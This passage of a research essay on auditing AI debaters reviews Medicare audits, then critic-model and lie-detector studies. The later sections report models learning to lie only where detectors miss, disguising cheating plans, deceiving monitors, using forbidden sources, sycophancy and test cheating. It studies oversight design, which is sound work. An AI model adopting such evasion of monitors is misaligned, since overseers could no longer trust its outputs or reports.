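Providers presumably appeal when they think they have a good case, so the reversal rate among appeals should be higher than the error rate among all findings. But counting every unappealed finding as correct would make the auditors look too accurate. Healio's *OIG report on Medicare appeals seeks to make it harder to win* (2020) makes a similar point about other Medicare reviewers. If 60% of appeals succeed, that does not prove 60% of all rejections were wrong, but some rejections nobody appealed might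 have been wrong too.

The people hearing appeals may make mistakes as well. In a 2010 sample that covered all Medicare appeals, administrative law judges, who handle the third stage, ruled for providers in 56% of the providers' appeals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Providers Filed 85% of Medicare Appeals in 2010*. Healio's columnist thinks such high success rates show that second-stage reviewers misapply the law, but the government's inspector general interprets the same figures differently. When two adjudicators disagree this often about the same records, a reversal is weak evidence that the original accusation was false.

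The independent contractor's assessment was much more favorable, scoring every recovery auditor at least 95% accurate for claims adjusted between August 2014 and July 2015, according to RevCycleIntelligence. The contractor examined random samples of findings, which avoids the problem of selective appeals. But by then Medicare had stopped most reviews of whether a hospital stay was necessary, so the auditors were presumably working on easier questions than in 2011.

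More recent accounts still show substantial reversals. In fiscal 2022 Medicare collected $464.7 million in overpayments and lost $115.7 million to appeals, equal to about a quarter of that amount, according to CMS's *Appendices* to its annual report. The appeals figure covers only the first stage of appeal, and some of it may relate to money collected in earlier years. After $72.9 million in fees, $41.9 million repaid to providers and the programme's running costs, Medicare kept $220.7 million.

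The same accounts show that the easiest checks recovered little money. Automated reviews, which need no medical records, corrected overpayments on 37,592 claims worth $6.2 million, while manual reviews corrected 171,178 claims worth $458.5 million. Similarly, a debate auditor that brought only charges a program could verify might miss most of the damage from lies.

#### What the audits deterred

Four private firms each audited one region, some far more aggressively than others. Shi used these differences to estimate the effect of auditing after 2011, when Medicare first let the firms challenge unnecessary hospital stays. She compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a regional border. Hospitals with worse habits might attract more audits, so she measured each firm's aggressiveness by how often it audited other hospitals in the same state.

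When a firm audited one percentage point more of a hospital's admissions, the hospital admitted about 2% fewer Medicare patients. Each dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. About 90% of the saving came from admissions that hospitals avoided, and the rest came from refunds that auditors and hospitals disputed. An operator who judged a debate auditor by the number of lies it proved could similarly miss most of its value.

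Deterrence can also discourage honest conduct. A hospital might turn away a patient who needs a bed because it fears a wrongful finding. Shi tested this using a 2013 rule that protected stays spanning two midnights from audits of medical necessity. Patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight were less likely to stay through two midnights than those who arrived just before it, so their admissions were more likely to be audited. Hospitals began admitting fewer of these later arrivals. For moderately ill patients, the chance of admission fell by up to a quarter.

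These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days, which suggests that most of the avoided admissions had been unnecessary. The test used emergency visits in Florida, and its data left out deaths, so it can't rule out every kind of harm. Hospitals also spent $178 to $218 on compliance for every $1,000 Medicare saved. They spent much of this early, partly on software that checks whether a patient's condition meets the insurer's rules for admission.

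Admissions stayed lower even after Medicare reduced the audits. This is encouraging for a scheme meant to teach debaters habits that outlast the penalties. But hospitals had bought software and trained staff, and they knew that audits could return. A model trained against an auditor might learn an equally lasting habit of checking its statements, or one that disappears when it detects that it is not being audited.

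#### Why Medicare paused the audits

The hospitals fought back by appealing. From 2011 to 2013 the number of appeals reaching the judges rose by 500%, and by mid-2014 about 800,000 were waiting, according to an online appendix by Shi. Hospitals had coordinated some of these filings to overwhelm the process. CMS offered to pay hospitals 68% of the value of each disputed claim if they dropped all their appeals. Hospitals dropped almost 350,000 appeals for about $1.5 billion.

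Medicare paused almost all the audits in 2014. When reviews of hospital stays resumed in late 2015, it limited how many the firms could conduct, and auditing never returned to its earlier level. The settlement paid for good and bad appeals at the same rate, so it did not distinguish the auditors' true findings from their false ones. The same could happen in debate if every charge automatically entitled a debater to a long reply and an appeal. Filing those replies would take the debater almost no effort, but the adjudicator would have to read them all.

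Finding errors also did little to prevent them unless someone acted on the results. During the pilot, the auditors identified 58 types of error that each cost Medicare more than $1 million. GAO found that Medicare and its contractors had taken no corrective action on 35 of them.

In 2026, Medicare began testing a more automated version of paid review, called the WISeR model. Companies use AI and data analysis to review certain treatments before Medicare agrees to pay, and earn rewards for reducing unnecessary spending, according to *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026) by MedPAC, an independent agency that advises Congress on Medicare. These rewards also give companies a reason to reject necessary treatments unless somebody checks their decisions.

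### Checking, penalties and the differences between the schemes

The schemes differ in who checked an accusation and what a false accuser stood to lose:

| Scheme | Who checked | What a false accuser risked | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief-takers | A jury, often relying on the accuser's testimony | Severe punishment if exposed | Gangs framed innocent people |
| Rule 11 from 1983 | The judge hearing the case | Legal costs and possible sanctions | Opponents filed too many motions |
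| Rule 11 from 1993 | The same judge, after a chance to withdraw | Legal costs and possibly the opponent's costs | Lawyers could withdraw groundless filings without penalty |
| SEC tips | Agency staff, before any action | Prosecution for deliberate lies, little for weak tips | Two people sent over 40% of tips |
| False Claims Act | Justice Department and courts | Legal costs, including the defendant's if the suit was frivolous | No reliable count of false accusations |
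| Medicare pilot | CMS contractors, then appeals | Nothing, since firms kept the fee | Hospitals complained of aggressive findings |
| National Medicare audits | The same, plus an independent contractor | The fee, and possibly future work | Too many appeals for the judges |

Independent checking explains these results better than the size of the penalty does. The thief-takers risked the harshest punishment but did the most harm because the courts rarely investigated them. People who send the SEC weak tips risk very little, but agency staff can usually discard the tips before they hurt anyone.

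Rule 11 fits this explanation less well. The judges were independent and already knew the case, yet opponents still overused the 1983 version. A lawyer could gain from a sanctions motion even if it failed, because the other side had to spend time and money answering it. A debate auditor would have a similar motive if its reward depended on a particular debater losing. Giving it the same bounty for charges against either side would remove that motive.

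The source of the evidence may matter more than either factor in the table. Thief-takers could invent a robbery and then testify about it. Recovery auditors worked from the hospital's own records, so they could misread a patient's condition but had little opportunity to invent one. An auditor model that must cite a debate record saved by the operator would be more like the recovery auditors, at least for charges such as misquotation. If the model could add its own account of what a document meant or what a debater intended, the adjudicator would again have to rely partly on the accuser.

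None of these cases isolates the effect of a single rule, such as a penalty for false charges. Medicare started recovering fees from mistaken auditors at about the same time as it added independent checks, and in 2011 it let auditors review much harder questions. The 1993 revision of Rule 11 changed the withdrawal period, the judge's discretion and who received the fines at the same time.

The accusations also differ. Thief-takers accused people of capital crimes, while Medicare's auditors often disputed whether a patient should have stayed overnight. MedPAC stresses that improper payments need not involve fraud, and most result from missing documents or other errors. Shi's results are therefore better evidence for penalizing careless misquotation than for catching deliberate deception. A hospital can make its bills more accurate by improving its records, but a debater that must defend the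 wrong answer may have no accurate argument that would win.

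## Training an auditor to find lies that can be verified

Before awarding a bounty during training, the operator has to know whether a statement the auditor called a lie really was one. The auditor learns from thousands of rulings, and each wrong ruling rewards the wrong charge. The operator can plant the lie, check the statement against evidence outside the debate, or ask a person to rule.

The simplest way to get verifiable lies is to plant them. In the bridge debate, the operator could start from an honest record, change "once" to "now that" in Debater A's quotation, and note the change. Any charge against that quotation is then known to be true without an investigation. A model can easily make such changes, and it can plant omissions as well as false statements. But planted lies may be very different from those a debater would tell when trying to win. The auditor could also learn to spot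 alterations instead of lies. For example, if Debater B's next turn responds to the original wording, the mismatch could reveal the altered sentence. The operator can prevent this by altering the turn before Debater B responds and letting the debate continue from there.

External checks work on statements that debaters made. A program can search for a quotation, repeat a calculation or run code as often as the operator likes, but it can't decide whether Debater A misled the judge by leaving out a sentence about the cables.

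People can rule on such questions, but slowly. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that programmers with a median of five years' experience took about fifty minutes to review one model-written answer and caught far fewer planted bugs than models did. Human rulings may therefore be least reliable on the charges where an auditor would be most useful.

| Source of the answer | Cost | Realism | Coverage |
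|---|---|---|---|
| Planted lies | Low if a model plants them | Planted lies may differ from those debaters tell | Any lie that someone can think of and plant |
| External checks | Low once the tool exists | Debaters' own statements | Quotations, calculations, code and recorded facts |
| Human rulings | High | Debaters' own statements | Almost anything, with more mistakes on hard questions |

### Planted bugs and CriticGPT

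McAleese and colleagues, then at OpenAI, combined planted errors with human ratings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. They collected most of their training data in three steps:

1. A contractor added a subtle bug to one of ChatGPT's answers and described it as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the team didn't strictly enforce this.
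3. The contractor ranked three model-written critiques alongside one based on the contractor's own description of the bug.

A reward model then learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT trained to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. A rater who already knows about a bug can at least tell whether a critique found it. The team also collected rankings for unaltered answers, but raters agreed with each other less often, and critics trained on this data performed worse.

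Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. Part of this drop is probably because the team chose natural bugs that a person had already noticed, so they were easier for people to find.

The team tested whether the planted bugs were recognisable as edits by training models to guess which answers someone had altered. Small models did poorly, but performance improved steadily with model size. A strong auditor might likewise learn to recognise the operator's editing instead of the debater's lies.

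CriticGPT also invented problems. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false claims and trivial complaints. The team controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + *m* × number of passages criticised.

The number *m* works like a bonus for each criticism the critic makes, true or false, and only the reward model's score limits how many it makes. Raising *m* produces longer critiques. The standard setting averaged four criticised passages per answer.

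Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments. These teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false claims. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Later methods have removed most of the human work. Models now write the planted errors, a program or a source lookup can check each error the critic reports, and the critic keeps learning as the model it criticises changes. It is less clear whether critics now report fewer nonexistent errors, because the later papers use different tests and don't compare their critics with CriticGPT.

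### A reward for one accusation at a time

*RLAC* ("reinforcement learning with adversarial critic", 2025) presents the training method most like a bounty for an auditor. A generator model writes a text, a critic picks the statement most likely to be wrong, and an external validator checks only that statement. If the statement is wrong, the critic scores 1 and the generator 0, and if it is right, the scores are reversed.

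In one experiment, the generator wrote eight-sentence biographies. Both models began as copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each training round worked as follows:

1. The generator wrote ten biographies of the same person.
2. The critic brought four charges against each biography. Every charge gave a reason, a sentence number and the disputed claim in no more than eight words.
3. The validator confirmed that the sentence really contained the claim, then checked the claim against Wikipedia.
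4. Training made the critic more likely to bring charges like those the validator had upheld, and the generator more likely to write biographies like those that had survived.

Without the first half of step 3, the critic could attribute an invented falsehood to the biography and collect its reward, much as the thief-takers profited from invented robberies. A debate adjudicator would likewise need to check that a debater made the alleged statement before considering whether it was false.

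RLAC raised the share of the generator's facts that were correct from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but used about 439,000. At fifty minutes each, RLAC's checks would have taken people 64,000 hours. Judging one claim should be quicker than reviewing a program, but even at five minutes each, the checks would have taken one person more than three years of full-time work.

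After sixteen rounds, about 60% of the critic's charges were false, but by then the biographies contained few errors to find. In the matching test with the smaller Qwen3-4B, 18% of the trained generator's facts were wrong, so a critic choosing facts at random would have been right about 18% of the time. The trained critic was right about 40% of the time. A critic that the team froze at the start was right about 19% of the time, hardly better than choosing at random from its own generator's biographies. These comparisons are rough because the critics made their charges during training, while the facts were counted in a later test.

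The critic's prompt also required it to name exactly one error in each biography, even if there were none. A penalty for false accusations therefore wouldn't change the critic's choice, because its best option would still be to name the claim most likely to fail verification. RLAC's results are good evidence that a critic can learn where to look for errors, but they provide no evidence that it can learn when to report none.

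The training depended heavily on the validator. When the team replaced the validator's rulings with random ones, the smaller generator's accuracy fell to 60.7%, slightly below its 61.9% before training.

In the early rounds, while the critic was still naming minor or nonexistent errors, it lowered the larger generator's accuracy from 65.3% to 64.1%. A debate operator could reduce this problem by training the auditor on planted lies before its accusations affect any debater's reward.

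In a second experiment, the critic looked for bugs in computer programs. It wrote one input meant to make a program fail, and the validator ran that input through both the program and a reference solution. If the outputs differed, the charge succeeded. The critic didn't have to supply the right output, so it had fewer ways to invent an error. Another model had written the reference solutions, so the validator could also be wrong. The team kept only reference solutions that did very well on the original tests.

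RLAC raised average scores on coding benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2 for one version of the model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another. A method that ran every available test did almost as well, reaching 52.3 and 55.9, but it executed 7.86 million tests, compared with RLAC's 192,000. As with the biographies, about 40% of the critic's accusations identified a real error, and the main benefit of training a critic was that it reduced the number of checks needed.

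### Training a second model to plant the errors

RLAC's critic has fewer mistakes to find as the generator improves. Two other methods solve this problem by rewarding a second model for planting errors that the critic will miss.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a game for mathematics in *SPC* (short for "self-play critic"). Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct played against each other. One, the "sneaky generator", rewrote a correct step from a solution to make it wrong. The other, the critic, classified the step as correct or incorrect.

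To check automatically whether the rewritten step was wrong, the team had another model finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. The rewritten step counted as an error only if the model reached the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the rewrite. If the critic caught such an error, it scored +1 and the sneaky generator scored −1. If the critic missed it, the scores were reversed. A rewritten step that did no harm also counted against the sneaky generator. The critic saw ordinary correct steps as well, and lost reward if it rejected them.

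The sneaky generator needed that check on harmless changes. When the team removed it, only 12.1% of the rewritten steps stopped the other model from solving the problem, down from 21.5% before the game began. A model can fool a critic by writing something true, so an operator who rewards planted lies only for escaping detection may get true statements instead.

The check measures consequences rather than falsehood, so it overlooks errors that leave the final answer unchanged. In debate, an operator could run the judge repeatedly with the original and altered quotations and see whether the verdict changed. A change would show that the wording mattered, but not that the quotation was false, because true evidence changes verdicts too. The test would also miss a misquotation that supported the correct answer. The operator would still need the original report to check whether a quotation was accurate.

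The two players also had to be well matched. The first round of training raised the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of solution steps labelled by people, from 70.8% to 76.8%. After that round, the sneaky generator fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered accuracy to 72.0%. The same generator fooled the original critic 32.5% of the time, and training on the games between those two raised accuracy to 77.7%.

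Overall accuracy hides how often the critic accused correct steps. Chen and colleagues also report results on PRM800K, another set of steps labelled by people, and DeltaBench, which contains much longer solutions written by reasoning models:

| Critic | PRM800K: errors caught | PRM800K: correct steps rejected | DeltaBench: errors caught | DeltaBench: correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
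| Before the game | 74.2% | 32.2% | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| After round 1 | 86.1% | 40.6% | 49.3% | 31.6% |
| After round 2 | 76.9% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 31.8% |

Round 1 made the critic harsher on PRM800K and more lenient on DeltaBench. After round 2, it did better than the original critic on both measures on PRM800K. On DeltaBench, where the solutions are longer, it accused far fewer correct steps than before but still missed almost half the errors. Debate records are also long, so the DeltaBench results are probably more relevant.

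Chen and colleagues also used the critic to make other models redo steps it rejected. Combined with a vote among five attempts, this raised one model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 16.7% to 23.3%. The contest has 30 problems, so the gain is only two more correct answers, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, set up a similar game. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas other reward models may look only at the final answer. Here it served as the detector, while a generator tried to corrupt correct steps without being noticed. Both players started from Llama-3.1-8B and received these rewards:

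| What happens | Generator | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| The step is wrong and the detector accepts it | +1 | −1 |
| The step is wrong and the detector rejects it | 0 | +1 |
| The step is still correct and the detector accepts it | −1 | +1 |
| The step is still correct and the detector rejects it | −1 | −1 |

The generator loses a point only when it fails to plant an error, not when the detector catches it, so it has an incentive to keep planting errors even against a strong detector. An operator could use the same scoring for a model that plants lies in debate records, but not for the debaters.

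Juneja and colleagues used a program to decide whether a step was wrong by comparing it with a textbook solution. The altered step had to be between half and twice as long as the original and share most of its text. The program then checked the algebra, numbers and units. An honest debate record could replace the textbook solution, but only for statements that a program can compare as precisely as equations.

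The generator's errors grew subtler during training. In one math problem, a die's numbers change after the first roll. Early on, the generator miscounted the odd numbers. Later it misread the rule for changing the die. By the end, it did every calculation correctly but took a plain average of two probabilities, although one case was twice as likely as the other, so it got 1/4 instead of 2/9.

Half of the detector's training examples were correct steps, and the rest came from current and earlier versions of the generator. The earlier versions were included so that the detector would still catch older tricks. Juneja and colleagues report that the detector improved other models' answers by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest comparable detector. A plain average of their published scores gives about 2.3 points, and one of the printed averages for the rival method seems too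 low for the scores it summarises. The detector still appears to help, but by less than the paper claims.

The detector often accepted solutions that applied a theorem without meeting its conditions. In one case, a model used a test for alternating series on a series whose terms didn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely managed to produce errors of this kind. If so, the detector learned to find only the kinds of errors the generator could produce.

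### Rewarding silence, and adjusting for rare lies

The +1/−1 rule rewards the detector for accepting correct steps as well as for rejecting wrong ones. If *q* is the probability that a step is wrong, rejecting it earns 2*q* − 1 on average and accepting it earns 1 − 2*q*, so rejecting is better when *q* is above one half. An auditor with an equal bounty and penalty, a perfect adjudicator and no deduction for filing has the same threshold. Unlike the detector, the auditor scores zero whenever it stays silent, even if it misses a lie.

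Scoring the auditor's silence discourages it from ignoring difficult lies, but the operator can do this only if it knows whether the statements nobody charged are true. It mostly knows this when it planted the lies itself, although a sentence it left unchanged might contain a debater's own lie. In an ordinary debate, the adjudicator rules only on charges, so the operator has to rely on a bounty. It might make sense to train the auditor with the +1/−1 rule on records with planted lies first, then switch to a bounty on real records.

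This plan has a statistical problem. Both mathematics games used roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps in training, but lies in debate may be rare. Suppose an auditor trained on such a mixture says it is 90% sure that a statement is a lie, which means odds of 9 to 1. If the real share of lies is π, the correct odds are

(real odds) = (training odds) × π / (1 − π).

If 2% of statements are lies, the odds become 9/49 and the real probability is about 16%. To be right half the time, the auditor would need an uncorrected probability of 98%. This correction assumes that planted lies look like real ones, and it requires an estimate of π, which the operator may not have.

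If 20 of 1,000 statements were lies, the SPC critic, at the rates it achieved on PRM800K, would flag about 15 of the lies and 247 of the 980 honest statements, so 94% of its charges would be false. A higher threshold would reduce the false charges but also let more lies through. The 25% for SPC's critic is the share of correct steps it wrongly flags, whereas the 60% for RLAC's critic is a share of charges, so the lower figure doesn't make SPC's critic more trustworthy.

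These experiments used small models that are now well behind the best available, and a stronger auditor would probably raise fewer false alarms.

### An auditor that reads the judge's internal signals

The methods so far use text. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small classifier, called the Auditor, on the internal activations of a reward model. The reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, much as a judge scores debaters. The Auditor estimates the probability that a high score reflects a good answer instead of a trick, but it doesn't make accusations or earn a bounty.

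The Auditor first plays a game against a language model called the Hacker. The Hacker receives the reward model's score, minus a penalty that grows as the Auditor rates its answer more suspicious. The Auditor trains on good answers that people preferred and that passed a separate check, and on suspicious answers from the Hacker.

Not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is a trick, so the team needed a way to choose suspicious ones. It looked for answers that scored higher than the one people preferred but had different activations from a good answer. This evidence is indirect and doesn't prove that an answer is a lie. The team measured detection by AUC, the probability that the Auditor ranks a random good answer above a random trick, where 0.5 is guessing. Choosing examples with the indirect evidence achieved an AUC of 0.82, about the same as the 0.80 achieved with better evidence,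 the tasks' own measures of cheating. Choosing them at random achieved 0.58.

After the game, the team froze the Auditor and used it to train a new chatbot. If the Auditor thinks an answer is genuine with probability *A*, the chatbot receives

reward-model score × *A*^γ,

where γ sets how severe the discount is. With γ = 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one rated 0.21 keeps only 4%. These were the Auditor's average ratings for good answers and tricks.

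The discount greatly reduced both sycophancy and cheating. Sycophancy was measured as how often a chatbot abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees. Llama-3.1-8B did this 67.6% of the time after ordinary training and 36.4% after training with the Auditor. Cheating on programming tests fell from 56.9% to 18.4%, though the rate had been only 3.8% before this training. Solutions also passed slightly more of the held-out tests.

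Beigi and colleagues report false-positive rates of 4.4% to 6.8% and false-negative rates of 5.2% to 8.6%. These rates look too low to be consistent with the average AUC of 0.82. The error rates for sycophancy imply an AUC of at least 0.85, and those for the other two tasks imply a higher minimum, so the error rates and the average AUC presumably come from different sets of answers. The AUC is the safer guide to how the Auditor would perform on new material.

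A similar classifier could read the activations of the judge model in a debate and discount victories that seem to come from tricks. It wouldn't need an adjudicator for each victory, but like other suspicion scores, it wouldn't give the debater a specific accusation to answer. It also couldn't be used with human judges, because it needs the judge's activations.

### From finding errors to finding deception

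Most of these critics look for mistakes in mathematics, code or biographies. Whether this skill transfers to finding deception in debates depends on how far an auditor generalizes beyond its training examples, and the evidence on that is mixed.

CriticGPT trained mainly on code, but it also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that reviewers had rated "flawless", and most of those tasks didn't involve code. Juneja and colleagues' detector trained only on mathematics, yet it caught a model's failure to convert centimetres to metres in a chemistry problem. In tests on university science problems, it improved on a rival detector by one to two percentage points for each of four solver models. With the weakest solver, though, a prompting method with no trained detector scored higher, at 47.6% against 43.2%.

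Beigi and colleagues tested transfer most directly, by training their Auditor on one kind of trick and testing it on another. When it trained on sycophancy and was tested on needlessly long answers, or the reverse, its AUC was 0.75 to 0.77, close to its performance on tricks it had trained on. When either the training or the test involved cheating on programming tests, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, little better than guessing. All three tricks exploit a reward model, but the Auditor learned no general signal that covered them. Similarly, an auditor that has learned to find altered quotations may be almost useless against misleading omissions, so the operator would have to plant examples of each and test them separately.

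Some of these experiments come closer to deception than others. RLAC's generator had no incentive to hide a particular mistake. The sneaky generators and the Hacker were rewarded for fooling a detector, so their outputs are closer to lies. But the sneaky generators changed one step at a time and never had to defend it. A debater could repeat a lie, support it with a genuine source, or answer an accusation of lying with a plausible explanation. It could also adapt to the auditor's methods over thousands of debates.

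The methods also do not reward the critic for reporting misleading omissions. If Debater A made only true claims about the bridge but left out the bearings, RLAC's validator would find each claim true and reject the charge. An auditor rewarded by that validator would learn to ignore such omissions. None of these experiments trained a critic on rulings about what a debater knew or should have disclosed.

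It is also untested whether an auditor can find a few lies in a long record full of honest advocacy. A checker of mathematics solutions can flag every wrong step, but a debate auditor must not flag permissible advocacy. Training would need many records in which a debater argues hard for the wrong side without lying, so that the auditor loses reward for calling such arguments dishonest.

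## How debaters and the auditor adapt: honesty, evasion and collusion

In the deterrence condition, a debater's chance of detection is fixed, but training can change it. Suppose the auditor proves 90% of altered quotations and 20% of misleading omissions. If a lie gains 1 point and the penalty is 2, an altered quotation earns −0.8 on average and an omission earns 0.6, while honesty earns nothing. Training would then teach Debater A to leave out the engineers' sentence about the bearings instead of rewriting it. The auditor would prove fewer lies, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the debater had become honest.

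Karnofsky warns of this outcome in AI training generally. If developers penalise bad behaviour and then trust a model once the behaviour stops, they may in effect train it to misbehave only when nobody can catch it. Penalties do sometimes produce honesty, though, and recent experiments give some idea of when they do.

### Training with a lie detector

Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tested this without debaters or formal charges in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They built 65,000 conversations, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, a glitch has made an app recommend unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer denies it.

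They then trained a chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B, in four steps:

1. A simple classifier learned to recognise lies from the model's internal activations, using 5% of the conversations.
2. The classifier screened the other answers. Simulated experts judged the ones it flagged. Simulated cheap labellers, who tend to prefer lies they can't recognise, judged the rest.
3. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that passed scored 2, and a lie the classifier caught scored −1. The team turned these scores into random preferences, so a lie that passed beat the truth about 73% of the time and a caught lie about 12%.
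4. The chatbot trained on those preferences.

The last step used one of two methods. In GRPO, the chatbot writes eight answers to each prompt, and a reward model that has learned the preferences scores them. In DPO, the chatbot learns directly from the existing pairs of answers and never tries out its own. Samples of 100 prompts gave these results:

| Method | Lies the classifier caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
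|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The change was abrupt with GRPO. When the classifier caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the great majority of the chatbot's answers were deceptive, and nearly all of them got past the classifier.

A simple calculation of incentives would not predict this, because it considers only the average lie. If the classifier catches a share *t* of lies, the average lie earns 2 − 3*t* and the truth earns 1, so the truth earns more whenever *t* is above one third. At 57%, the average lie earns 0.29. But the chatbot tried many answers, and training reinforced the lies the classifier missed.

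Even at 95%, an undetected lie still received twice the reward of a truthful answer, but the training data contained too few of these lies for the reward model to learn what they had in common. The chatbot was honest partly because it hadn't found the exploit, which is less reassuring than if honesty had been the best-rewarded strategy. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model exact scores instead of noisy preferences, the classifier had to catch more lies to keep the chatbot honest. A more capable model might also find the exploit from fewer examples.

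The classifier caught more lies only by flagging more truthful answers. It caught about 68% of lies when it flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, about 91% when it flagged 1%, and more than 99% only when it flagged over 10%.

The other important factor was a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which was mostly honest. When the classifier caught about 68% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, many of them in the same vague wording. When the classifier caught 91%, the penalty's strength mattered much less.

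Debaters may not get the same protection. A model told to defend a wrong answer might already be inclined to mislead, so keeping it close to its starting point could preserve that tendency. Debate training also resembles GRPO more than DPO, because debaters try out their own arguments and learn which ones win.

### Larger models and automatic penalties

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and with smaller Qwen models. When the detector caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was fairly reliable when the detector caught at least 80% of lies and doubtful below that.

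These rates exclude the most obvious lies because they count only lies that scored below a fixed, lenient threshold. GPT-4o judged which answers were deceptive and agreed with people 86% of the time, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, though undetected lies in one answer out of seven would still be a high rate.

Larger reward models were at least as good as smaller ones at learning that undetected lies are rewarded, and they were better at it when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer. Larger models lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the training kept them close to that starting point, which seems to explain why they also lied less afterward. This explanation rests on correlations, so something else that changes with size could be responsible.

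The detector worked poorly on unfamiliar material. At its most sensitive settings, a version trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of the truthful answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With Qwen models, a detector trained on a different dataset flagged over 30% of truthful answers while catching 90% of lies. An auditor trained on planted lies could have the same problem when debaters come up with their own lies.

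Both teams also tried SOLiD-Defer, a version that penalises every flagged answer without asking an expert. It resembles an auditing scheme in which the adjudicator upholds every charge. In Cundy and Gleave's early results, it worked about as well as the standard version until the detector caught more than 90% of lies, at which point deception rose again. They suspect that the penalties on truthful answers helped the reward model learn what the detector reacted to.

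Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such rise. Undetected deception stayed at roughly 10% to 20% when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. The rate was no higher even with a mismatched detector that flagged about half of truthful answers.

In both studies the detector influenced only the labels, whereas a bounty scheme would deduct the penalty directly from a debater's reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite research suggesting that direct penalties are riskier. Models penalised for writing down plans to cheat learned to disguise their reasoning. Something similar happened when researchers used lie detectors directly in reinforcement learning, except when training kept the model close enough to its starting version.

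### A monitor that keeps learning

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained an agent and a monitor against each other. Their experiment resembles the auditing scheme but used records of tasks instead of debates. The agent earns reward for a result that looks good to someone who sees only part of its work. The monitor reads the full record and either accuses the agent of deception or reports that it found none. A fixed verifier, also a language model, rules on the accusation. If the verifier upholds it, the monitor gains reward and the agent loses it.

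Each accusation contains the deceptive behaviour, the evidence, and an explanation of how the evidence supports the accusation. A program first confirms that the behaviour and evidence appear in the record. The verifier then reasons step by step about whether they support the explanation. The monitor scores 1 for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and -1 for making an unsupported accusation or missing deception. The penalty for missing deception works only if the verifier detects what the monitor missed.

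In one task, the agent played a professional with a hidden motive or mistake, and a user asked about it. In another, called SearchQA, it answered questions and could look up the answers in a forbidden source. The agents had already learned to deceive before oversight began. The table compares ordinary training with two versions of the same monitor:

| Agent | Measure | Ordinary training | Frozen monitor | Updated monitor |
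|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Deception in role-play | 93.4% | 60.4% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Deception in role-play | 76.7% | 22.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Deception in role-play | 30.9% | 96.6% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Use of forbidden source | 99.7% | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Use of forbidden source | 99.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Use of forbidden source | 100.0% | 24.8% | 0.0% |

For Qwen3-8B in role-play, the frozen monitor was worse than none. The role-play figures varied widely, but updating the monitor helped in every row.

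The team also tracked deception during training with a simpler fixed monitor that gave only a verdict. Deception fell at first because the monitor caught the obvious cases, then rose sharply. The agent kept trying different wordings, and once a deceptive answer got through, training reinforced it until such answers dominated. The later deceptions were more elaborate. Agents invented respectable motives, blamed unrelated causes, or admitted a mistake but presented a deliberate act as an accident. A stricter fixed monitor didn't solve the problem because it interfered with learning the task.

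An updated monitor learns from the agent's new deceptions. Li and colleagues let it learn faster than the agent, so that new tricks would stop being rewarded before they became habits. Even a weaker monitor, Qwen2.5-3B, eventually kept Qwen3-8B's deception in role-play to 5.6%, though it usually needed more updates. Both models are small, and a 3-billion-parameter monitor supervising an 8-billion-parameter agent is a modest test of whether weak auditors can supervise strong debaters.

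The paper also proves that, with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, every equilibrium has an honest agent and an accurate monitor. The result still holds if the verifier makes mistakes, as long as its average error on any accusation is less than half a point. A wrong ruling that turns a score of 1 into −1 is a two-point error, so a verifier that makes errors of this size must be wrong less than 25% of the time.

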